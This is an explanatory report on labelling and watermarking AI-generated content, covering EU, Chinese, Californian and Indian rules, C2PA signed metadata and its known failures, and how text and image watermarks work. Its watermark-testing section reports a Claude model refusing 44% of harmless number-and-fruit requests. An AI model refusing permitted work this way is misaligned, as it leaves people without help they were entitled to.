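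### The food recall, hop by hop

In the food-recall example, an agent's report passed from model A through model B, a freelance editor and a news site to a reader's screenshot. Suppose the news site is in the EU and runs the agent. Suppose also that the companies behind the two models and the image generator all offer finished systems in the EU and have signed the Code.

When the agent asks model A for a report, no person is involved, so the agent has nobody to inform. The report goes straight to model B, and if nobody is meant to see it and nobody does, model A's provider has no duty to mark it. Taken literally, this exclusion would stop applying if an employee of the news site read the report in the agent's log. In practice, the provider will probably mark the report anyway, because it can't tell where the text is going.

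Model B's translation is exempt from marking, but shortening a report is much like summarising it, so model B's provider must mark the result. The provider has no duty to look for model A's watermark or carry it over. Signatories to the Code by Bontcheva and colleagues try to preserve metadata marks on material that users put into their systems, but plain text has no metadata.

If model B had only translated the report, a text written entirely by AI might have reached the editor without either model's provider having to mark it. A regulator could close this gap by treating the whole chain as a single system whose provider must mark whatever reaches a person. The guidelines support that reading, since they apply the marking duty to agents that produce content for people. The provider would then be the agent's vendor, or the news site if it had assembled the chain for its own use.

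The freelance editor has no separate duty under Article 50. An editor who works by hand is not using an AI system, and one who uses AI on the site's behalf and under its control is not a deployer in their own right. Signatories to the Code must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but that prohibition does not cover ordinary rewriting that happens to weaken a text watermark, and nobody has to restore the watermark afterwards.

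A food recall concerns public health and consumer safety, so the news site must label the text when it publishes it, unless the editor's work qualifies it for the review exemption. Comparing the names in the report with the official recall notice counts as a substantive check, but improving the prose doesn't, even if the editor rewrites a third of it. The published page doesn't show which of these the editor did. The wrong name is evidence of a careless review but doesn't prove one, since careful editors also miss things.

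Different rules apply to the photograph. If readers could take it as authentic, the site must label it even if someone has reviewed it, and the image generator's provider must have marked it. A compliant page could therefore label the picture as AI-generated but not the article, even though the error is in the article. A reader might reasonably conclude that a person wrote the text.

The reader who takes the screenshot is acting privately and has no duty, and the platform only carries the post. A label that the site placed inside the picture survives unless the reader crops it out, while one that the site's software displayed on top of the picture survives only if it was visible when the reader took the screenshot. For very large platforms, the European Commission mentions one measure from the Digital Services Act, the prominent marking of realistic but false images, audio and video, whatever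 tool produced them. A screenshot of a mistaken article hardly fits that description.

So even if everyone complies, the wrongly named company may find a labelled photograph, an unlabelled article and perhaps a damaged watermark from model B, none of which would show where its name entered the text.

### China, California and India

Three other jurisdictions ask more of platforms, or require marks that carry more information. The table compares their main rules with Article 50.

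| Rules | Start | Content | Makers of AI tools | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marking by older systems | Text, images, audio, video | Machine-readable marks and detectors | No duty if they only carry content |
| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Visible or audible labels in many cases, and metadata | Check uploads and add notices |
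| California, SB 942 as amended by AB 853 | 2 August 2026; platforms from 1 January 2027 | Images, audio, video | Hidden disclosures, a free detector and an optional visible label | Read, display and preserve origin data |
| India, amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Realistic images, audio, video | Labels and permanent metadata, where feasible | Large social media services ask users, verify and label |

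China's measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other government bodies in March 2025, sort uploads into three groups. If a file's metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata does not, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected AI content. In all three cases, the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. The file therefore records at least one step after generation, which EU law does not require.

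The Chinese rules also require ordinary users to declare AI content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools for doing so. A provider may still give a user a copy without a visible label if the user asks for one, but it must first explain the user's responsibilities and must keep records for at least six months.

In the food-recall example, the Chinese rules would place duties on both the reader and the platform. The reader would have to declare the AI content if they knew about it. The screenshot would probably lack the original metadata, so if the reader declared nothing, the platform could act only on a visible label or other traces. The "suspected" group is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it depends on detectors that can be wrong, and a mistaken notice could discredit a genuine photograph.

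Chinese authorities have enforced AI rules on a large scale. In June 2025, before the measures took effect, the Cyberspace Administration reported that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign covered several kinds of abuse, so the figure does not measure compliance with labelling rules.

California's law applies to the makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their hidden disclosures must identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as feasible. The EU Code only encourages including most of that information. When a maker licenses its system to another company, California requires the contract to oblige the licensee to keep the disclosure function working. If the maker learns that the licensee has disabled it, the maker must revoke the licence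 within 96 hours. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

AB 853, which California enacted in October 2025, postponed the start of SB 942 from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check whether content carries origin data in a widely adopted standard format, let users see that data and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users record the origin of what the device captures, which would help people authenticate real pictures. But the law doesn't cover text, so model A, model B and the article would all be outside it, and only the photograph would need a mark. If a screenshot had already removed the origin data, a platform would have nothing to display.

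India's rules, announced on 10 February 2026, likewise omit plain text. They cover material artificially or algorithmically created or altered with a computer, if people are likely to mistake it for a real person or event. The definition does not require AI, so it can include a convincing forgery made with ordinary editing software. The rules exempt routine editing in good faith. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label synthetic uploads. A service that knowingly allows unlawful synthetic content can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts.

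The Indian rules also cut the time for removing unlawful content after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. The deadline applies to unlawful content however it was made, so it covers material that has lost its marks. But three hours leaves a platform little time to question a bad order.

### Removal whether an image is real or AI-generated

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, focuses on the harm to the person depicted. It criminalises knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, subject to further conditions. The offence covers both authentic images and "digital forgeries", meaning images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones. Prosecutors have to prove slightly different things for each kind, so an image's origin still has some relevance in a criminal trial.

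A victim who asks a platform to remove an image published without their consent does not have to show whether a camera or a model produced it, or which model it was. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to offer a process for such requests. The victim identifies the image, says where it is and states in good faith that they did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. It does not need a watermark or a detector to decide. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that fail to comply.

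This works at the end of a pipeline because the person harmed can recognise themselves, however many steps the image has passed through. The approach would be harder to extend to the food-recall article. The wrongly named company can recognise its name too, but a platform would have to investigate whether the accusation was false before it could fairly remove the post. Even for intimate images, civil liberties groups have criticised the quick procedure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, warned that people could use false requests to suppress lawful material. The Act gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest its removal.

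After a removal, the duty to search for further copies covers identical ones, but a version that was cropped or altered along the way may not count as identical. The victim may then have to find that version and send another request.

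## Signed metadata that records where a file came from

Nobody can tell where the food-recall photograph came from just by looking at it, so anyone who wants to know needs a record. Signed metadata, one of the two layers of marking that the EU Code requires for images, attaches that record to the file. Photo files have long carried details such as the date and the camera model, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that anyone can easily edit these unless they are signed.

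The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group that includes Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The group calls its records Content Credentials in public and manifests in technical documents. C2PA (2026) sets out the format in version 2.3 of its specification, dated January 2026, and version 2.4 followed in April.

### What a manifest contains

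A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Each assertion is a statement about the file. Some describe actions, such as creating or cropping an image, and others identify ingredients, which are existing files used to make the new one. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0* documents open-source software from the Content Authenticity Initiative, C2PA's partner organisation. It lists three kinds of ingredient, which are the parent of the new file, a component of it, and an input to a computation that produced it, such as a reference picture given to an image generator.

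One assertion must be a hard binding, which ties the manifest to the file through a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short string, and in practice nobody can find two different files that produce the same string. Changing one pixel therefore changes the hash. The hash cannot cover the manifest because the manifest must contain the hash. The software therefore skips the part of the file where the manifest will sit, called an "exclusion range", and may exclude other metadata too.

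The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the software then signs the claim with a private key. This single signature protects the whole structure. Changing the claim makes the signature invalid. If an assertion is changed, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if the covered part of the file is changed, it no longer matches the hash in the hard binding.

C2PA attributes only some assertions to the signer, which the claim lists as "created" assertions. A separate list of "gathered" assertions holds information from elsewhere, such as text that a person typed, and the signer does not vouch for it. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* shows the same two lists in version 2.4.

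The signer is usually a device or a piece of software, not a person. Its certificate links the signing key to a named holder, and C2PA maintains a trust list of the authorities that issue such certificates. A checker, meaning software that verifies manifests, can reach three levels of approval:

- **Well-formed:** the manifest follows the rules of the format.
- **Valid:** it is also unchanged since signing, the certificate was in date, and the checker has not found that the issuer revoked it.
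- **Trusted:** the certificate also comes from an authority on a trust list that the checker uses.

### The recall photograph, tool by tool

Suppose the photograph in the food-recall article shows a warehouse full of recalled jars. Four tools handle it, and all support C2PA.

| Step | Actions recorded | Ingredient | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Created, with an AI model as the source | None | Image generator |
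| Cropped | Opened, cropped | Generated image | Photo editor |
| Captioned | Opened, caption added | Cropped image | News site's picture library |
| Published | Opened, resized, published | Captioned image | News site's publishing system |

Each tool computes a new hash and adds its own manifest to the earlier ones. Only the newest hash can match the published file. A checker can still verify the older signatures, but not the older hashes, because the file does not contain the earlier versions of the picture. Each tool therefore checks the image on opening it and stores the result in its own manifest. Anyone who checks the published photograph relies on the photo editor's report that the generated image matched its record.

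With all four tools cooperating, the checker shows that AI generated the picture and which products cropped, captioned and published it.

Suppose someone crops the picture in an old program that does not support C2PA. If the program leaves the manifest in place, the hash no longer matches, and the picture library records a failed check when it opens the file. The site's own manifests can still be valid. According to C2PA, the next signer implicitly attests to the unrecorded crop, so people can decide whether to trust the file based on whether they trust that signer.

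If the old program discards the manifest, the picture library receives an image of unknown origin. The news site then signs it without mentioning AI, and its staff will find no reminder in the file to label the picture. A checker finds a trusted manifest from a news site. Every statement in it may be correct, but it omits that AI made the picture.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this set of statements about this file, and that nobody has since changed the statements or the part of the file that the hash covers. It does not prove that the statements are true. C2PA explicitly excludes that question from its scope, and even its "trusted" level concerns the signer's certificate, not the content of the record.

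Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) write in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that the cryptography can provide assurance that signed metadata is accurate, but the specification does not guarantee this. If the caption on the recall photograph names the wrong company, the mistake remains in the signed metadata. Because a person typed the caption, it belongs among the gathered assertions, so the news site's software does not attest to it.

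A signature from an AI company also does not prove that AI created the content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a Content Credential from its model Claude signals that Claude processed the file. Claude may only have converted someone else's work to another format. Readers of the record have to check the listed actions as well as the signer's name.

A missing signature proves even less. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has them. Susser and colleagues point out that a missing record could be grounds for suspicion only if people signed everything, including ordinary photographs. People are far from doing so. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* page reports manifests in only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) at the start of July 2026.

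### How files lose the record, and how to recover it

Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its metadata. A screenshot is a new image, so it never had the old manifest. Conversion and re-saving may remove the manifest or leave it attached to a file whose bytes have changed, in which case the check fails although the picture looks the same. Some older image formats, such as BMP, cannot store a manifest. Platforms also remove manifests when they process uploads. The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of a picture sent as a Facebook message and then downloaded. He notes that keeping the manifest would add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to every file, which is expensive for a large platform.

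Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added a way to attach metadata to plain text, which the EU Code treats as unable to carry it. Software can encode a manifest as invisible Unicode characters inside the text. The hash covers the wording, so the check would fail if the freelance editor in the recall example changed one word. It would also fail if someone copied two paragraphs out of ten, though C2PA asks checkers to indicate, where possible, that the passage looks like a fragment of a longer signed text. A translation is new text, so model B's output would carry model A's manifest only if the software around model B added it.

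C2PA's remedy for lost records is to store a copy elsewhere and use the content itself to find that copy. It calls this a durable Content Credential.

1. A tool stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. It also embeds a watermark that refers to the manifest, or records a fingerprint of the content.
2. Someone later finds a copy of the picture without a manifest. The checker reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint.
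3. The checker queries the repository, which returns the stored manifest.

Recovery only works if a repository still holds the manifest and the checker knows where to look. The link is also weaker than the original one, because the hash in the recovered manifest will not match a compressed or cropped copy, and only the watermark or fingerprint connects that copy to the manifest. C2PA warns that fingerprints are not statistically unique and forbids tools from using such a link as a hard binding. An attacker may be able to craft a picture that matches somebody else's record.

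In the recall example, the reader's screenshot shows a whole web page, so a checker would have to detect the photograph's watermark within that larger image or isolate the photograph before comparing fingerprints. If it succeeded and only the image generator had stored a manifest, the recovered record would show that AI made the picture, but not who cropped or captioned it, or anything about the article's text.

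### When metadata and watermark disagree

A file can carry metadata and a watermark that contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced such files in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and embedded a 256-bit watermark in each with Meta's Pixel Seal tool. They then signed two versions of every image. The metadata in one version accurately stated that an AI model had created the picture. In the other version, the metadata misleadingly recorded only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the field that would have disclosed AI.

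Both manifests passed the cryptographic check, and the watermark detector still recovered 99.9% of the bits on average. The researchers submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checker that does not look for watermarks. The site identified the image as AI-generated when the honest manifest was attached, but presented it as human-edited when the misleading one was. Its only warning in either case was that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves.

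Nemecek and colleagues propose a joint audit, in which a checker reads a file's watermark and manifest and flags the file if it has an AI watermark but its valid manifest doesn't mention AI. They tested the audit on 3,500 images, including copies they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing, and it classified every image correctly. They also suggest that C2PA require software to look for existing watermarks before it signs a file.

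The perfect score partly reflects the design of the experiment. The researchers used a single robust watermark whose contents they knew, and nobody tried to remove it. They included no signed photographs from real cameras. In practice, an auditor would need access to many companies' detectors. The misleading manifest they print lists only an edit. Since version 2.1, the specification has required an ordinary manifest to record that software created or opened the file. A strict checker might therefore reject the misleading manifest, though a forger could easily add the missing action.

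The experiment shows that current tools can present viewers with a misleading history without anyone breaking the cryptography. But a contradiction doesn't prove deceit. If an old program stripped the manifest from the recall photograph but left its watermark intact, and the news site then signed the picture in good faith, the same conflict would appear. The audit would give the site's staff a reason to check the picture's origin, which makes it more useful than either layer alone.

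### Failures in cameras, certificates and checkers

Researchers have also found cases in which C2PA failed to provide what it promised, though it never promised that signed statements would be true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checker still reported the signature as valid and another checker, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

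Checkers can miss a revoked certificate because C2PA makes checking for revocation optional. It did so to protect privacy, since the permitted method asks an outside server about a specific certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloading lists of revoked certificates would reveal less about what someone is inspecting, but the specification forbids that method.

Other failures involve data that the signature does not cover. Google's Pixel 10 Pro placed GPS coordinates in an exclusion range. The researchers changed the coordinates in a signed photograph, and a checker displayed the false location without flagging the change. Under C2PA's rules, the signer is not responsible for coordinates stored this way, but few users who see a location next to a valid signature would know that.

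Timestamps have a similar weakness. An outside authority issues a trusted timestamp to certify that a signature existed at a given moment. Because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, the researchers could replace it with a different one without detection. A manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

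Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA certifies products without a technical review. They recommend mandatory revocation checks, hashes that cover the entire file and independent security audits, and they advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until the problems are fixed. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addresses none of their concerns. Krawetz is a prominent critic of the standard, but the findings do not depend on his general view of it because the team's main examples are real files and products.

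The forgeries mostly help someone who wants to pass off a fake as a genuine photograph. They matter less for the EU's marking duty, because someone who wants to hide that AI made an image can just delete the metadata.

### Journalists and their sources

Signed metadata that helps readers trust a photograph can also expose the person who took it. WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules, examined this risk in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The study sets out seven scenarios of misuse, and around thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026).

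Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one of the scenarios. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name, even though she did not use AI.

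WITNESS also warns that a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work may carry verified credentials. A government could do this without changing the specification. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reviews technical methods for connecting commercial and government identity systems to C2PA records. Checking a file can also put viewers at risk by creating a record of what they looked at.

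C2PA says its core standard does not cover the identity of people or organisations. Including a name requires an extension, such as the identity assertion from the Creator Assertions Working Group. When software uses a signed file as an ingredient, the standard also lets it redact assertions from the earlier manifest, provided the new claim records what kind of information it removed. It may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding. C2PA gives the example of a human rights organisation that receives footage of police violence, removes the details of the person who filmed it, and can still show that the credential is valid.

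EU law does not require providers to add names either. But none of this would have protected the filmmaker, because her software added her name automatically. The press freedom group could hide her name from the public by redacting it, but only after receiving it, and the original file would still exist. Requiring software to leave out identity unless the user adds it would address this case more directly than a right to redact.

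Some sources also need protection from the recipient. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show an affiliation with a news agency without giving a name. The agency would rather not be able to identify the photographer, because a court or government could compel it to. Paquin explores ways of signing, from pseudonyms to full anonymity. Full anonymity would protect the photographer even if the agency had to hand over its records, but the agency could not find out which of its photographers had signed a fake.

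## How watermarks are embedded and detected

Copying a paragraph from a web page usually loses the signed metadata, but it keeps any text watermark because the watermark is a pattern in the choice of words.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The main text watermarks change how the software draws the token, without changing the model.

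### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described an early scheme that later researchers still use for comparison. It works as follows:

1. The software feeds the previous token and a secret key into a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
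3. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token and converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws the next token, then makes a new split for the one after.

Anyone who has the key can rebuild every split from the finished text, without running the model.

A stricter version bans red tokens entirely, so if "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model can't write the name. The bonus avoids this problem. With δ = 2, a model choosing between two equally likely words, one green and one red, picks the green one 88% of the time. But if the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9% before the bonus, that probability stays above 99% even when the name is red and every alternative is green.

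To test a passage of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones, g. A writer who doesn't know the key should hit the green list about γT times, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. In an unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, about 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If 130 are green, the excess is 30, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 100,000 passages.

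That figure is not the probability that a person wrote the passage. A platform that checked ten million unmarked passages at this threshold would still flag about a hundred of them.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, which a small model generated in response to excerpts from news articles. The passages had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages at a threshold of z = 4. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorised human text.

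Repetition can produce false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that uses the full name twenty times gains twenty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once. Another remedy is to base each split on several preceding tokens, which *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) examines.

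The scheme also changes what the model writes. Suppose a model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%. With δ = 2 and each word equally likely to be green or red, the first word comes up only about 83% of the time, averaged over all possible lists. The bonus shifts text towards words that the model originally gave a lower probability.

### Changing only the source of randomness

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid this. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to generate a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then computes r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token, and picks the token with the highest result. For example, a token with p = 0.9 and r = 0.5 scores 0.46 and beats one with p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, which scores 0.35. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with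 exactly the probability the model gave it. The chosen tokens still tend to have high values of r, and a detector with the key can look for that.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares such schemes to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are as random as before for everyone playing, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out where the moves came from.

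Researchers call this kind of watermark distortion-free. *TTMark* (2026) defines the term to mean that the probabilities, averaged over the secret key, exactly match the original model's. But a provider does not change its key for every sentence. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding tokens determine the next token, so a user who asks the same question repeatedly may keep getting the same answer.

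### SynthID-Text and its tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text replaces the single draw with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. It then draws a set of candidates from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and a coin toss settles ties.

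Suppose model A has written "The company has asked shops to" in its food-recall report, and the tournament has two rounds. The software draws four candidates: "remove", "withdraw", "remove" again and "return". In the first round "remove" scores 0 and the other two words score 1, so "withdraw" and "return" each beat a "remove". In the second round "withdraw" scores 1 and "return" scores 0, so the report continues with "withdraw".

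The detector recomputes the scores for each token in a passage and averages them. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running them all would take more than a billion candidates per token, but the software can calculate each token's probability of winning directly. Each round reduces the randomness left in the choice of token, so later rounds add less and less evidence.

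A tournament with two competitors per match doesn't distort the choice of any individual token, because the scores don't favour any word on average. To extend this to a whole response, the software skips watermarking wherever the same four tokens have already appeared. More than two competitors per match would strengthen the signal but lower the quality of the text.

To test whether watermarking affects quality, Google served watermarked responses to part of Gemini's traffic and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates across nearly 20 million responses. The differences were not statistically significant. In a separate study, human raters who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

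This is strong evidence that users do not notice the watermark in a single answer. It is weaker evidence about variety across answers, because a person rating one response can't tell whether a thousand others resemble it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their configuration somewhat reduces that variety.

OpenAI's newer scheme, textGrain, sets an explicit limit on how much the watermark may reduce entropy, the standard measure of how open a choice is. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, gives an example from Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper. A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the odds are still even. With any one key, both words remain possible, but entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.88.

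### Why short, factual and code outputs carry little signal

All these schemes need places where the model could have chosen a different word. A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy, but if one of them has a 99% chance, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice.

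A longer text can compensate for a weaker watermark, but it has to be much longer. In the worked example, 65% of the 200 tokens were green and z was 4.24. The same share in a 50-token passage gives a z of only 2.12, which unmarked text reaches about once in 60 passages. The EU Code's exemption for text under 200 tokens therefore makes statistical sense. If a factual text offers fewer free choices, so that only 57.5% of its tokens are green, the excess over chance is half as large and a detector needs 800 tokens, four times as many, to reach 4.24.

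OpenAI's results show the same pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower". Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported a higher detection rate, but the results aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's target false positive rate of 1% was hundreds of times higher than theirs, and they used a much weaker model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which suggests that text watermarks could get harder to detect as models improve.

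Susser and colleagues explain that code usually has less entropy than stories because much of it has to be exact. Anthropic says the watermark can still be embedded in arbitrary choices in code, such as the wording of comments. The EU's exclusion of source code from the marking duty matters less than it might seem, because much code would have carried only a weak signal anyway.

Proofreading leaves few traces of a watermark because almost all the words remain the author's. Claude's translations do carry a watermark, since Claude chooses every word, although the European Commission does not require providers to mark translated text. If model B in the food-recall example were Claude, its whole contribution to the article would be marked, but the manufacturer's name would hardly affect the detection score because a translator has almost no choice about how to write it.

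### Images and audio

Google uses the name SynthID for its watermarks for images, audio, video and text, though the methods have little in common. Software can add SynthID's image watermark to a finished picture because the watermark does not depend on choices made during generation. One neural network makes tiny changes across the pixels, and a second learns to recognise them. During training, developers can compress, crop and recolour the marked pictures so that the networks learn a pattern that survives such changes. For audio, Google DeepMind has described turning the sound into a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time), adding the watermark there and converting the result back into sound.

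A picture has much more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million colour values, and nobody notices if many of them shift slightly. The photograph in the food-recall article could therefore carry a far stronger watermark than the text beside it. Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames in this way.

### What companies had deployed by December 2026

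Text watermarks existed well before most companies used them. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from August 2024 that OpenAI had kept a finished watermark unreleased for about a year. Google was already using SynthID-Text in Gemini when it made it open source in October 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in the second half of 2026, and both named the EU AI Act as the reason.

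Anthropic uses its own version of SynthID-Text. At the start of December, its coverage table listed text watermarks for every Claude model in the table, from the new Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way to restrict it by region, and it also covers Claude models used through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model picks less likely words. Claude does not generate audio or video natively, so Anthropic's marking duty is narrower than Google's, as the United Nations University notes.

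On 5 October, OpenAI announced that it would add the textGrain watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU "over the coming weeks". Developers anywhere can turn it on for certain models in OpenAI's API, where it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company does not appear to have announced that it completed the EU rollout by the 2 December deadline. Since May, it has marked images with both signed metadata and Google's SynthID.

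If the news site's agent used an OpenAI model through the programming interface and the agent's vendor left the watermark off, as it is by default, the recall report would leave that model unmarked. The vendor might then be in breach of its marking duty, but nobody could find out by testing the text.

Meta, Microsoft and Mistral accepted the same commitments when they signed the Code. Their signatures don't show which method each company uses or which of its models already carry a watermark, and this is hard for outsiders to check. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for Claude's watermark without the key by asking the model to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. If the text is watermarked, changing the digits should shift the choice of fruit, because a watermark depends on the preceding tokens.

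Ten versions of an established test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked. One possible reason is the rule that leaves repeated contexts unmarked. If the software counts the user's prompt as earlier text, copying a number from the prompt will turn off the watermark exactly where the test looks for it. Desyatirikov showed that this can happen in an open model but could not establish whether it happens in Claude.

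A redesigned test did find an effect. The probability of the favoured fruit varied with the last digit by 57 percentage points on Fable, compared with 7 and 12 on two Claude models that Anthropic did not yet list as marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result counted as inconclusive under rules set in advance. An open model without any watermark also showed a shift of that size. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began marking the two comparison models and one of them developed the same pattern without refusing any requests. A regulator checking whether a company complies would do much better to test known outputs with the company's own detector. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was disappointed that the general public cannot use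 those detectors on text.

### Identifying the model or identifying the user

A text watermark from Anthropic or OpenAI indicates only that one of that company's models was probably involved. Anthropic says its key can't detect another company's AI or distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that a press release drafted by people could carry an AI signature if the press office used Claude to clean it up or translate it. According to Anthropic, a translation would very likely carry the watermark, but text in which Claude only corrected a few commas would not.

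A watermark can also carry a message, such as a number identifying a user or session. For example, the software might encode the number bit by bit, using one green list for a 1 and another for a 0. *A Trustworthy Watermarking Framework for LLM-Generated Food Safety Content* (2026) proposes such a scheme for text about food safety. The scheme does not alter the choice of word where the next word is nearly certain, as with technical terms and fixed expressions, and it moves on to the next bit only after embedding the current one.

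Embedding a message in a watermark requires a lot of text. Identifying one user among a million takes 20 bits. If the 200 tokens in the worked example carried all 20 bits, each bit would have ten tokens, and a detector would misread about one bit in six. Error-correcting codes reduce these errors but require even more text.

If each of a million users had a separate key, a detector would have to try a million keys on each passage. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per key, an unmarked passage would match about ten users by chance. Accusations based on such matches would nearly always be wrong, so the threshold would have to be far stricter than for a mark that only shows whether a model produced the text.

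Providers also have legal and commercial reasons to keep users' identities out of watermarks. The European Commission does not want marking to involve information about creators, and PLMJ, a law firm, notes that the Code recommends additional metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data. Customers might avoid a writing tool that secretly put their names in the text, and such a tool could expose a whistleblower who used it to draft an anonymous complaint. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that could reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

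A watermark that helps a checker recover a lost C2PA record has to refer to that particular record, so it identifies a file. It may also lead to a person, depending on what the record contains.

Even if the watermark leaves out the identifier, a company that stores its models' outputs could search them for a matching passage and find the account that requested it. Dathathri and colleagues mention such searches as an alternative to watermarking and warn that they raise privacy concerns, because the company has to keep everything its users generate. An investigator could use the watermark to identify the company, then ask a court for the logs.

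## How well watermarks survive rewriting, removal and forgery

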